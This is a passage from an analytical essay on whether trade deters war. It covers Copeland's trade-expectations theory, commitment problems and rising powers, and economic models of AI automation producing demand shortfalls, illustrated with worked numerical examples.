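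To restrain war, trade also has to be large relative to the stakes of the dispute. If the prize and all the costs of war are ten times as big and trade is still worth $10 to each side, trade lowers the chance of war only from 25% to 22.5%. If Washington and Beijing valued the outcome of a crisis over Taiwan far above their trade with each other, trade would do little to restrain them. Gartzke and colleagues likewise expect economic losses to deter only minor contests.

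The volume of trade also doesn't show how much a country gains from it. A country that can easily switch suppliers loses little when trade stops, but it may lose a great deal if a cheap part has no substitute. War does not always end trade, and Gartzke and colleagues cite research by Katherine Barbieri and Jack Levy showing that states often trade with the enemy. They also cite James Morrow's point that firms avoid trading with countries their own government may soon fight, so the countries most likely to fight may have the least trade to lose.

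### Cutting ties instead of fighting

Gartzke and colleagues had another explanation for why trading countries fight less. A government that threatens war may be bluffing, and its rival cannot tell from words alone. If the government breaks off valuable trade or finance and accepts the loss, the rival learns that the threat is serious and can make a better offer. Countries without such ties have fewer ways to prove their resolve short of using force.

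In this account, financial ties restrain governments better than trade does because investors react to the risk of war. When a crisis begins, they withdraw their money or demand higher returns, so escalation hurts a government financially before any fighting begins. In 1911, France sent troops to Fez in Morocco, Germany demanded compensation, and talks broke down in July. France and Britain began withdrawing funds from German banks, and by September the withdrawals threatened Germany's ability to stay on the gold standard. In November, Germany recognized Morocco as a French protectorate.

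The other example is the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt to regain control of the canal. The United States started selling pounds on November 5 and threatened to block Britain's access to the IMF's reserves. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day. Neither case is a clean test. Germany's banks bore most of the damage in 1911, so that crisis looks as much like coercion as like a costly signal from France. In 1956, the United States and Britain were allies and unlikely to fight each other, as Gartzke and colleagues partly concede.

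If the signaling theory is right, an embargo can replace a military threat, and a dispute that escalates from tariffs to embargoes need not escalate to war. But a government can't signal resolve in a crisis by cutting off trade it already cut off years earlier. Polachek and Xiang add that breaking off trade proves resolve only if the trade was valuable, so signaling depends on opportunity costs too.

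Kirshner (2007), in *What Does Finance Want?*, finds that bankers dread war because they value economic stability above almost everything else. Lenin, by contrast, expected them to push their governments toward war. Kirshner's cases include the Spanish-American War, Japan between the world wars, and the Falklands crisis, when British bankers failed to support Margaret Thatcher, their political ally. He does not always consider their caution wise. French bankers between the wars opposed an assertive policy even when caution seemed to go against France's interest, and a government that listens to its bankers may appease a rival it ought to resist.

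Bankers cannot always prevent war. *The Leninist Theory of the First World War* (Past Speaks, 2017), a business historian's blog post, describes archival research showing that bankers tried to hold governments back in 1914. Banks may also object less to a distant war than to one that involves their own country. *Violent Conflict and Cross-Border Lending* (De Haas, Mamonov and colleagues, 2025) examines loans by 14,021 creditors to firms in 179 countries between 1989 and 2020. During conflicts, foreign banks cut their overall lending relative to domestic banks, but lent significantly more to military and dual-use industries. This shift was stronger among banks from countries that were not aligned with the country at war. The finding is compatible with Kirshner's, since these banks were lending into wars that did not involve their own countries.

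### Whether conquest pays

The most serious challenge to Angell's economics came from Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). As Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, summarizes it, Liberman studied five occupations of industrial societies:

- Belgium and Luxembourg under Germany, 1914–1918
- the Ruhr and Rhineland, 1923–1924
- the Japanese empire, 1910–1945
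- Western Europe under the Nazis, 1940–1944
- Eastern Europe under the Soviet Union, 1945–1989

Liberman found that a ruthless conqueror can suppress resistance and extract a great deal from a modern society, though many scholars had assumed that nationalism makes any occupation a quagmire. He found that occupations that failed, such as Belgium's, did so because the occupier was not ruthless enough. Modern societies are also richer, so there is more to take. But he left out the cost of the war itself and any punishment by other states, and he accepted that conquest is usually unprofitable once those are included.

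Brooks doubts that the five cases are typical. A country that fights hard, as Britain did in 1940, is less likely to end up under occupation, so a study of occupied countries will include a disproportionate number that were easy to control. The Soviet case also fits Liberman's thesis badly. One estimate put the cost of the Soviet empire at up to 3% of national output in 1980, with nearly two-thirds of that spent in Eastern Europe. In 1988, the Soviet premier was shocked by a report that subsidies to the East European allies came to $17 billion a year.

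Brooks then argues that conquering the most advanced economies has become less profitable even if nobody resists. In 1914, 76% of foreign direct investment, meaning businesses that companies own abroad, was outside Europe and North America. By 1993, 70% was in Western Europe and North America, and companies had spread their production across many countries. Nike, for example, did its management and research in Oregon but all its manufacturing abroad, so an invader of Oregon would not have captured its factories.

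Skills are also hard to carry off. A conqueror can ship grain or machines home, but many machines are of little use without the workers who know how to run them. New products also need investors who will take risks, and investors would hold back because no court or election stops an invader from seizing their profits. The invader would then have to supply the money itself, at the expense of its own economy. Brooks does not consider any one of these arguments decisive, and he applies them only to the richest countries.

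Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues (2020), in *Productive Pacifists*, attribute the decline of conquest for profit to a shift from land to production as the main source of income. States that still depend on income from land keep a strong economic motive to take more of it. This leaves open why rich countries do not seize oil, which is easy to extract whatever the local people think of the occupier.

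Coe and Markowitz (2021) argue in *Crude Calculations* that higher productivity has two opposite effects on the profitability of conquest. A productive country needs fewer people and machines to conquer a given target, but it gives up more civilian output for each one it uses. Which effect is larger depends on whether innovation is mostly military or mostly civilian, and it has been mostly civilian since at least 1950. Coe and Markowitz estimated what the United States and Iraq could gain by conquering the oil and gas of the Persian Gulf, and concluded that conquest is generally unprofitable for today's high-productivity states. If AI improved weapons faster than it improved civilian industry, conquest could become profitable.

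Nuclear weapons make most of this calculation unnecessary between great powers. In the bargaining example, if B would lose more from war than it could possibly win, it prefers any offer to fighting. Gartzke and colleagues note that economic losses are seldom that large, but that the losses from a nuclear war would be. This makes it hard to tell how much trade has contributed to the absence of war between the nuclear powers. These states can still compete by raising the risk of war and waiting for the other side to back down.

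### Cheaper goods and self-sufficient states

Schumpeter would have seen overcapacity as a source of more goods for the buyer, whereas Hobson saw an excess that had to be forced on someone. If AI cuts prices by 30% on goods that make up a tenth of a household's spending, the household can buy everything it bought before and keep 3% of its budget. The importing country is better off, and a war with the supplier would end that benefit. The exporting country would lose sales and jobs. Richer countries also have more that a war could destroy.

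This argument has two weaknesses. First, the gain is spread thinly over millions of buyers, while a worker whose factory closes may lose most of their income and has a foreign competitor to blame. Second, growing wealth reduces the danger only if it grows faster than the value of what the states are disputing. If governments come to believe that a lead in AI will bring lasting military superiority, the value of that lead could grow faster than the wealth from trade.

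Automation might also eliminate much of the trade that is said to restrain war. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), a collection of imagined ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone, describes how this could end in war. In one scenario, robots take over mining, farming and manufacturing, and cheap solar power reduces the need for imported energy. States then make most things for themselves, sometimes even when importing would be more efficient, because they value independence. Each comes to regard the others as expendable and expects them to feel the same. Diplomacy through trade becomes less effective, and each state's preparations for war alarm the others. Militaries hand their defenses to fleets of drones with fixed rules for retaliation, and a border violation sets off a chain of automatic attacks that no leader can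 stop.

Critch and Tsimerman offer this as a possibility to guard against and give no evidence of how likely it is. In the bargaining example, ending trade worth $10 a side removes a restraint and raises the chance of war from zero to 25%, though neither state has gained a new reason to fight. If drones also halve A's cost of fighting, the chance rises to 37.5%. So a lower cost of fighting may be as dangerous as the loss of trade. Neither figure includes the chance that machines start a war before anyone has made an offer.

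Automation may weaken Brooks's argument too. He assumed that an advanced country's wealth is mostly in its people's skills. If robots do the work, an invader might need fewer cooperative workers, and more of the country's wealth would be in mines, power plants and land, which an army can hold. The defenders could still destroy data centers or erase software before retreating.

Full self-sufficiency is a long way off, however. Even with robots to do the mining, a country must import the metals it does not have. Advanced chips depend on machines and materials from several countries, and a chip factory costs so much that it usually needs customers around the world to pay for itself. Solar power replaces imported fuel, but most countries import the panels. So far, the AI boom has increased trade between the United States and Asia.

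Even a country that could make everything would gain by importing what others make at a lower relative cost. Robots would narrow the cost differences that come from wages, but not those from climate or geology. Total trade could therefore shrink a good deal, yet losing the rest would still be expensive. But dependence on a few minerals or chips does not always favor peace. A country that must import the metals for its robots has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the seller, but if it expects the seller to cut it off, it may consider seizing the mine.

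## The view that expectations and relative power decide

Scholars who hold the third view focus on a government's expectations and relative power, because the volume of trade alone does not explain its choices. A country that imports the metals for its robots might seek good relations with the seller or attack it, and it could import the same amount in either case.

### The same trade with two outcomes

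The political scientist Dale Copeland set out the best-known version of this view in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He measures a country's dependence by adding what it gains from trade to what it would lose if a partner cut it off. Defenders of the commercial peace count the gain, while realists, who think that states care above all about their security, count the loss. Copeland gives an example in an exchange with three reviewers (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*). A country starts with an output of 100, and trade raises it to 110 by letting the country specialize. If its partner then stops trading, output drops to 85, because the country no longer makes some of the things it needs. Its dependence is the difference between 110 and 85, which is 25. A partner whose output rose to 107 and would drop to 95 has a dependence of only 12, so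 it can threaten to stop trading with less risk to itself.

Now suppose that trade continues for one period and the more dependent country earns 110. Its government then decides whether to fight for control of the supplies and markets it needs. Say that war would leave it with 95 in the second period, after allowing for the damage and the chance of defeat. If q is the probability it gives to trade continuing, peace is worth

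110q + 85(1 − q)

which is more than 95 only if q is above 40%.

| Government's estimate that trade will last | Output in period 1 | Expected output in period 2 under peace | Value of fighting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 110 | 107.5 | 95 | Peace |
| 40% | 110 | 95 | 95 | Either |
| 20% | 110 | 90 | 95 | War |

Trade in the first period is the same in every row, so trade volumes alone cannot explain the difference. A country that had never traded would still have its 100 and no reason to fight for 95. Heavier trade increases both the gain from trading and the loss from being cut off. If specialization took output to 120 and a cutoff took it to 70, the government would keep the peace only if it were at least 50% confident that trade would continue. Copeland's historical examples are Germany between 1900 and 1914, which traded a great deal but expected others to shut it out, and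 the United States and the Soviet Union from 1972 to 1974, which traded little but expected to trade more.

A government's confidence depends on how reliable its partner seems. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, list six developments that Copeland thinks can make a partner less reliable, including quarrels over third countries, a legislature that rejects the executive's trade policy, and the partner's fear of the dependent country's growth. A nervous government that arms or seizes territory can also give its partner a reason to restrict trade, which confirms the government's fears. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral and thinks that leaders who see the danger will often hold back.

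For a country with overcapacity, the main trade threat is high tariffs on its exports, which are usually less serious than losing an essential import. A carmaker can look for other customers, but factories cannot run without fuel. City Journal's *How Commerce Drives Foreign Policy* summarizes Copeland's argument that states turn to hard-line policies when they expect lost trade to weaken them militarily in the long run, and when this danger outweighs the risk of escalation. Lost car sales might not meet that test. The theory also implies that a tariff's predictability matters more than its size. A high rate that both governments expect to last may be less dangerous than a low one that could become an embargo next year, which is a reason to value the cap in the current truce between Washington and Beijing.

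Copeland tested the theory on 40 periods of great-power history between 1790 and 1991. He judged that economic ties mattered in 30 of them, and that trade expectations helped explain 87% of those 30, against 10% for the liberal argument that trade deters war. The 10% figure is weak evidence against the liberal argument. Benjamin Fordham, one of the reviewers, objected that the sample consists of crises and wars and the years leading up to them, and omits rivals that stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. If trade prevents crises, most of the evidence for that would be in the periods Copeland left out.

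The other difficulty is knowing what leaders expected. Copeland concedes that nobody can measure this accurately, since most of the leaders are dead and the living would refuse to answer, so he relies on government documents. But leaders who have decided on war have a strong reason to write that an enemy was about to strangle their country's economy, and a historian who knows that war followed may give such passages too much weight. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, add that Copeland does not trace expectations to any objective feature of the international system. A better test would estimate what leaders expected before a crisis began, perhaps from stockpiles, long-term supply contracts or treaty limits on tariffs, and would include rivals that never fought.

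Fordham also doubts that the theory is a rival to the commercial peace. He argues that a government that goes to war loses future trade, so a proper measure of its losses from war should already use expected trade rather than last year's. He is largely right about the deterrent effect. In the previous section's bargaining formula, b would stand for the trade each side expects. Copeland adds the drop from 100 to 85, which gives a country a reason to attack that it would not have had without trade.

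### Gains that favor a rival

Another reviewer, Patrick Shea, pointed out that a country can recover from a cutoff by going back to making what it used to import, so its output should eventually return to 100. Copeland answered that this is little comfort if the recovery takes five years and the country's neighbors have meanwhile reached 115, 120 and 130. In his theory, leaders want security, which depends on how strong their country is compared with others.

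The same concern can make a state refuse a deal that would enrich it. Suppose one country has an output of 100 and its rival 80, and a trade agreement would add 5 to the first and 15 to the second. Both would be richer, but the first country's lead would shrink from 25% to about 11%. Political scientists call this a problem of relative gains. If military strength depends on output, the first country has to weigh the added wealth against the loss of safety.

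How much a state should worry about a rival's relative gains depends on its circumstances. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributed this concern to the constraints states face rather than to a fixed desire to stay ahead. A rival's extra wealth matters little if the rival cannot turn it into a usable military threat. Because a full-scale war between nuclear powers would ruin both sides, a few points of economic growth should matter less to them than they did to the great powers in 1910. They still matter if the richer rival can buy influence over other countries or win a limited war.

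Richard Maass, the third reviewer, asked why the country that gains less would agree to trade. Copeland answers that trade gives that country leverage, because the partner that gains more becomes more dependent and so has a reason to behave well. He adds that the partner may never catch up anyway, and cites American trade with China between 1985 and 2010. Maass thought this a bad trade-off, since the leverage weakens as the partner grows. He offered another reason to trade, which is that the partner can trade with other countries. If the United States refuses to sell to China and European firms sell instead, China still gets the goods and Americans lose the income.

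Rivalry reduces trade, though not by much on average. In *Rivalries, War, and Trade*, Garfinkel, Linask and Zylkin (2025) counted two countries as rivals if the leaders of each saw the other as a military threat. Using data from 1950 to 2019, they estimated the reduction at about 17%, apart from the effect of any actual war, and found large reductions in semiconductor trade. Governments' fear of relative gains may account for some of this, but companies also avoid customers they could lose in a war. The rivalry between the United States and China dates from 1996 in these data, and their trade grew for many years afterward. So a rivalry can last a long time before relative gains dominate trade policy.

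### Promises that a rising state cannot keep

In the bargaining model of the previous section, states fight because neither knows how much the other will put up with. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that even states that know everything about each other may fight because of a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger would like to promise not to use its future strength to demand more. Nobody can enforce that promise, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

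Suppose country A is rising, country B is declining, and they dispute a prize worth $100 in each of two periods. A war costs each side $20, and the winner of a war in the first period keeps the prize for both.

| | Sudden shift in power | Gradual shift in power |
|---|---|---|
| B's chance of winning now | 70% | 70% |
| B's chance of winning later | 20% | 50% |
| Value to B of fighting now | $120 | $120 |
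| Most that A can offer B now | $100 | $100 |
| What A will leave B later | $0 | $30 |
| B's choice | Fight | Settle |

If the shift is sudden, both would be better off with a deal that gave B $130 and A $70 over the two periods, because A can expect only $40 from a war. But no more than $100 of B's share can come in the first period. Once A is strong, it has no reason to hand over the other $30, and B knows this in advance.

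Fearon's own model has no last period. If the prize is worth 1 in each period, B attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after its rise, c_B is B's cost of war, and δ is the weight that each state gives to the next period compared with this one. In words, B attacks if it expects to lose a lot of power relative to what a war would cost it. It does not have to fear that A will attack later. It only has to dislike the peace that A will then be able to impose.

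A rising state can reduce the danger by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon cites an old diplomatic practice in which a power that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. A modern exporter could do something similar by building factories in the importing country, whose government would then control the skills and machines.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately, including wars over sources of strength such as strategic territory. He also argued that, even without such a shift, a state may decide that fighting a rival once to remove the threat is cheaper than paying forever for a large military to deter it.

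On this view, a trade surplus matters only if it changes the balance of power, which it usually does slowly, but AI could change that balance much faster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that AI agents turn capital into labor, so a country's economic strength may come to depend on how many advanced chips it has. They think a state that feared a rival's sudden rise might sabotage or attack the rival's data centers. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument and finds a significant risk of war shortly before one country develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

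The historical record is more reassuring. Monteiro and Debs note that large and rapid economic shifts are exceedingly rare. The examples Hendrycks and colleagues give are Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear program, and neither attack took place. Still, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so each side may misjudge who is ahead. They also report that China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American attack meant to stop such a race would be a response to a race that was not happening.

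Monteiro and Debs reverse the commitment problem. In their model, the stronger state controls resources or markets that a weaker state needs, and it cannot credibly promise not to take a large share of whatever the weaker state produces. The weaker state therefore invests too little and stays poor during peace. Suppose that it could produce 100 if it felt secure but produces only 60 because it fears the stronger state will take too much. Peace then means 40 in lost output. If the two sides' combined losses from a war would be 30, no settlement leaves both better off than fighting, and the weaker state may attack despite poor odds, even if its power is rising.

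Monteiro and Debs's main case is Japan in 1941, whose economy in 1940 was 23% the size of America's. Their theory implies less danger from China today. In their model, war becomes less likely as the weaker state's military power grows, because that state can protect more of what it produces. China is much stronger relative to the United States than Japan was, and a nuclear war would do far more harm than any inefficient peace. Monteiro and Debs also expect bodies such as the World Trade Organization to help by discouraging powerful states from singling out one country. Tariffs that Washington imposes under its own law weaken that protection.

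### Civilian factories as war potential

Overcapacity can change the balance of power largely apart from its effect on income, because civilian factories can support military production. Drones use batteries, electric motors, cameras and chips that also go into consumer products, and a yard that builds cargo ships has docks and welders that a navy can use. A country with many such plants can expand its weapons production quickly in a long war. If its cheap exports have forced similar plants abroad to close, its rivals have lost the same ability.

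If two countries each have 10 military production lines and 100 civilian ones, and a fifth of the civilian lines could switch to weapons, each country could run 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30 lines in a war. If a glut of exports then lets the first country expand to 150 civilian lines and shrinks the second to 50, the first could run 40 lines and the second 20. The first would have twice the second's wartime capacity, even though neither military budget had changed.

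In its submission, ITIF makes the economic half of this case, arguing that subsidized Chinese firms can sell below cost for years, while shareholders elsewhere soon lose patience and close or sell the business. According to ITIF, China's share of liquid crystal display production rose from under 1% to 72% in a decade, and it makes nearly 85% of the cathode material and over 90% of the anode material used in batteries. World solar panel prices fell by 80% between 2008 and 2013, and about 500 foreign competitors went bankrupt.

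ITIF is an advocate, and it wanted USTR to drop every country but China from its investigation. The market shares it cites show that rivals have lost industries, but not that Beijing planned this for military reasons or how many of the plants could make weapons. Cheap solar panels also meant cheap electricity for the countries that bought them.

The location of factories matters more to military potential than whether they are idle. American car plants were busy in 1941, but the government stopped civilian car production early the next year, and the companies switched to making tanks, trucks and aircraft parts. A country at war can do the same with a plant that was working at full capacity, so utilization rates are a poor measure of that potential. A glut closes plants in other countries, but efficient competitors can do that too, even without overcapacity.

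Conversion also takes months or years, so it would make little difference in a short war and none in a nuclear one. Idle cement works cannot make drones, and a drone factory is of little use without chips. Allies' factories also add to a country's power. Japan and South Korea have large shipbuilding industries, so on military grounds the United States should welcome their spare capacity, yet both face its new tariffs.

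### When trade leads rivals to arm

Economists have asked a narrower question: whether trade makes rivals spend more or less on weapons. *Arming in the Global Economy* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov, 2019) models two countries that dispute a resource such as oil or land. Each divides its labor and capital between producing arms, which win it a larger share of the resource, and producing ordinary goods.

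If the two countries trade with each other, arming has a hidden cost. A country that takes oil from its rival leaves the rival with less oil to make its exports, so those exports become scarcer and the first country pays more for them. Suppose an oil field is worth $10 million to the country that seizes it, but the resulting rise in import prices costs it $3 million. The net gain is then only $7 million, so the weapons needed to seize the field are also worth less to that country.

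The effect reverses if the rivals sell the same product to a third country instead of trading with each other. Taking oil from the rival then removes a competitor's goods from the market. If that raises the price of the first country's exports enough to earn it another $3 million, the field is worth $13 million, and both countries arm more than they would without trade.

The first result has an exception. If one country has far more capital per worker than the other, trade between them may lead it to arm more, although total arming by the two still declines. The second result applies to rivals that are alike. Garfinkel and colleagues also checked the predictions against data from the years around the end of the Cold War. Countries that traded more with their rivals spent less on their militaries, and those that traded more with friendly countries spent more. The researchers call this evidence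 suggestive. Rivals may trade more because relations have already improved, although the results held up in several tests meant to rule this out.

The United States and China resembled the model's first case when China mostly assembled goods that Americans had stopped making. As Chinese firms move into cars, machinery and chips, they compete with American, Japanese and German firms for the same customers. Economists use the term "export similarity" for the degree to which two countries sell the same products to the world. The United States and China would move toward the second case if tariffs reduced their direct trade while they competed harder in Asia, Africa and Latin America. AI could push them further in that direction if it lets both countries make the same broad range of goods.

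But the model applies only to a resource that rivals could take from each other, and markets for cars and chips can't be seized the way an oil field can. Garfinkel and colleagues cite the South China Sea as an example, but that dispute sets China against several of its neighbors rather than against the United States directly. The model also leaves out foreign investment and the damage that war does to trade. And it explains military spending rather than war itself. Such spending can rise for decades without a war, as it did in the United States and the Soviet Union.

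### How far to close a market

Relative-gains reasoning has no natural limit, because every sale benefits the seller and almost any product has some use in wartime. ITIF's examples of industries that China wants to dominate range from semiconductors and high-speed rail to vitamins, though it does not consider clothing from Bangladesh and Cambodia strategic. But a government that wants to protect a favored industry can usually find a military argument for it. The argument is more convincing if the rival cannot easily sell the product elsewhere and if losing the industry would leave a gap that allies could not fill.

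Closing markets also creates the danger that Copeland described. A government worried about relative power will restrict trade to slow its rival's growth, and each restriction gives the rival less reason to expect that the rest of its trade will last. In the first table, a policy that lowered the rival's confidence from 90% to 20% would turn peace into war before it had reduced trade at all. Copeland accepts that a state may have good reasons either to keep trade open or to restrict it, and argues that the choice depends on the details of each case. This is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since he can explain either choice after the event.

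Narrow, stable limits would harm a rival's expectations less than broad ones that change every few months. American limits on selling AI chips to China are the obvious current test. But Beijing cannot be sure a narrow limit will stay narrow, and Washington has no simple way to promise that it will.

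## Can automation produce more than a country will buy?

The surplus thesis assumes that a country can produce more than it can sell at home. The other two views don't depend on this assumption, since governments may value their trade, or fear losing it, with or without a glut. Economists who study AI have recently built formal models in which production exceeds domestic demand, using much the same idea as Hobson's excess saving.

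### A shortfall in spending

Take an economy that produces 100. Workers receive 60 and spend all of it, owners receive 40 and spend half, and firms invest 20. Total spending is 60 + 20 + 20 = 100, so everything sells. Automation then raises what the economy can produce to 120 and cuts the labor share from 60% to 45%:

| | Before | After automation, at full output | After firms cut production |
|---|---|---|---|
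| Output | 100 | 120 | 73 |
| Workers' income, all of it spent | 60 | 54 | 33 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 66 | 40 |
| Owners' spending | 20 | 33 | 20 |
| Investment | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total spending | 100 | 107 | 73 |
| Unsold output | 0 | 13 | 0 |

At full output, spending comes to only 107, which leaves 13 unsold. The lower labor share accounts for 9 of this, because it moves 18 of income from workers to owners, who save half of it. The other 4 would have gone unsold even if workers had kept their 60% share, because investment did not grow with output.

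More investment, public spending or net exports could fill the gap. Otherwise firms cut production, the workers they lay off spend less, and sales drop again. The decline ends when owners save no more than firms invest, which happens once owners' income is back at 40. Since 40 is now 55% of the total, output has dropped to about 73. The economy ends up smaller than before the machines improved only because, in this example, owners keep saving half their income, firms keep investing 20, and the government and central bank do nothing.

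### Fornaro and Wolf's slump

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, reach a similar result in a full model of a closed economy, meaning one without foreign trade. Firms in the model make goods by combining many tasks. Machines can perform only some of these, and progress in AI adds to the list. If J is the share of tasks that machines perform, K the stock of capital, L employment, and γ_K and γ_L the productivity of machines and workers, output is

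Y = (γ_K K / J)^J × (γ_L L / (1 − J))^(1 − J)

Firms in this model spend the same amount on every task. If machines do 40% of the tasks, their owners therefore receive 40% of the income, and the labor share is

wL / Y = 1 − J

where w is the wage. This rule is convenient but strict. If firms spent less on the tasks that machines made cheap, more of their money would go to tasks that still need people, and the labor share would fall by less or might even rise.

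Workers in the model spend everything they earn. Owners enjoy holding wealth for its own sake, and they save a larger fraction as they get richer. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) where it was, output changes in the ratio

Y_after / Y_before = J_before / J_after

In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, the machines' share of tasks rises from 40% to 43%. This could raise output by 10%, but actual output falls by about 7%. The production function implies that employment falls by about 13%, since each unit of output now needs less labor. Investment does not offset the fall in output, because firms have more uses for machines but expect weaker sales, and the two effects cancel out. Output therefore falls to about 40/43 of its earlier level, the ratio of the old machine share to the new one. The same calculation gives the result in the table above, where 40/55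 of 100 is 73.

Fornaro and Wolf say they are not predicting such a slump and expect the outcome to depend on policy. If the central bank sets interest rates to maintain full employment, the slump turns into a boom. Companies invest heavily at first, while workers' consumption drops. Later, workers receive 57% of an output of 110, or about 63, up from 60. Workers in the table would do worse, earning 54 even at full employment, and output would have to reach 133 to bring them back to 60.

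However, the central bank faces two difficulties, the first of which is inflation. Automation reduces the demand for labor, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so real wages fall through rising prices instead. If the central bank prevents this inflation, the result is unemployment. In the simulation, the problem passes as new capital makes workers more productive.

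The other difficulty comes later, when the investment boom ends and workers' spending is still weak. Full employment may then require an interest rate below zero, and a central bank can hardly cut rates that far. This happens in the simulation, and the economy gets stuck with high unemployment and low investment. But the simulated safe interest rate starts at only about 0.5% after inflation, which leaves the central bank little room to cut. A country that started with higher interest rates could absorb a larger shock.

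Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend employment subsidies, or equivalently lower taxes on labor. If the government pays part of each wage and taxes owners to fund it, hiring costs less, which restrains prices, and workers have more to spend. In the worked example, each unit moved from owners to workers adds only half a unit of spending, so filling a gap of 13 means moving 26, about a third of what workers would then earn. The model assumes that subsidies are too small to affect which tasks firms automate. One this large might well make people cheaper than machines in some jobs, and it would also reduce investment if the economy were already at full employment.

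### Why firms would not hold back

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competition keeps firms from limiting automation even if it destroys the demand they depend on. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but its rivals suffer most of the lost sales.

In the paper's illustrative example, a worker costs $100 and AI can do the same job for $30, so the firm saves $70 by automating. The worker replaces 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, which leaves their income $70 lower. They normally spend half of any income on the industry's products, so the industry's sales drop by $35. With seven equal firms, the one that automated loses only $5 of those sales, and the other six lose $30 between them.

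Each further task is harder to automate than the last, which eventually stops the firm. Let s be the saving per task, ℓ the sales that the whole industry loses per task, N the number of firms, and k a measure of how quickly automation gets harder. Then

share of tasks each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) / k

share that would maximize the firms' joint profit = (s − ℓ) / k

With s = 0.70, ℓ = 0.35, N = 7 and k = 1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, though all of them would earn more if they all stopped at 35%. Firms that know this still automate 65%, because that is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear the full loss of sales. More capable AI makes the problem worse because every firm hopes to take customers from the others, and they cannot all succeed.

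Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested six remedies and found that only a tax on each automated task fully corrects firms' behavior. The right tax equals the loss the firm imposes on its rivals, which is $30 here. A universal basic income does not change a firm's decision about the next task, because it gives the industry the same extra sales however much the firm automates. A tax on profits does not change it either, because it takes the same fraction whichever choice the firm makes. Retraining workers and giving them shares both narrow the gap between 65% and 35% without closing it. A voluntary agreement among the firms would not last, because each could earn more by breaking it.

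This verdict is about how much firms automate, not whether their goods find buyers. A basic income funded by taxing owners would add to spending and help fill the gap of 13, but firms would be just as keen to automate. In the model, prices fall until buyers take everything, so firms suffer from low profits rather than unsold goods.

The result also depends on strong assumptions. In the basic version, owners buy nothing from the industry. If they spent at least ℓ/s of their profits there, which is half in this example, the problem would disappear. Because the model covers only one industry, it treats as lost whatever owners spend on other goods and whatever AI suppliers spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that a model with many industries would make matters worse, because people who lose their jobs in one industry cut their spending in all of them. That argument is convincing only if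 owners save their gains, because if they spend them in other industries, those industries gain the sales that the first one loses.

The argument also depends on laid-off workers earning less than before. If they moved to better-paid jobs, each layoff would increase sales at rival firms, and competition would lead to too little automation. Evidence from earlier waves of layoffs supports this assumption, since the earnings of workers who lost their jobs fell sharply and stayed lower for a long time.

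Trade makes the trap worse. A company that sells mostly abroad loses almost no sales when it lays off workers at home, because they were never its customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also warn that taxing automation in one country could push it offshore, and they suggest international coordination or a border charge like those some governments have designed for carbon. A rival country would probably see that charge as a tariff.

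### What could fill the gap at home

Higher investment could fill the gap in demand. In the worked example, firms would have to invest 33 instead of 20, which is more than a quarter of output. That is possible during a building boom, but the new plants add to what the economy can produce, so the gap may be larger the next year. If the machines wear out quickly, much of the spending could continue because firms would have to keep replacing them. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) describes an economy in which replacing worn-out capital takes 11% of output without automation and 35% when automation is extensive. Consumption falls by about half in the same comparison, so households can be worse off even when investment absorbs much of what the economy makes.

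New goods could help if they led owners to spend 70% of their income rather than 50%, which would be just enough. They could also help by creating work that only people can do, which would raise the labor share again. Earlier technologies created many such jobs. Neither model rules out new jobs of this kind, but Fornaro and Wolf leave them aside, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count the pay from them as part of the income that displaced workers recover.

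Falling prices would also close the gap if money wages held steady. In the example, prices would have to drop by about a third for workers' 54 to buy what 80 bought before. But this works by restoring labor's share of income at the owners' expense, and owners would resist by cutting wages or closing plants. If wages fell as fast as prices, workers could buy no more than before and the gap would remain. Lower prices also make debts harder to repay.

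Finally, owners could spend out of their growing wealth as well as their income. Fornaro and Wolf assume that rich households spend an extra cent a year for each additional dollar of wealth. At that rate, to fill a gap of 13, wealth would have to grow by 1,300, which is nearly eleven years' output. If owners spent four cents, it would have to grow by 325. A stock market boom could provide part of that growth, but the extra spending would stop if share prices fell.

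### The American economy in late 2026

Labor's share of income is falling in the United States, as these models require. Workers received 52.8% of income in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest figure on record, according to a speech by Federal Reserve official Michael Barr (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). They received 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). Corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

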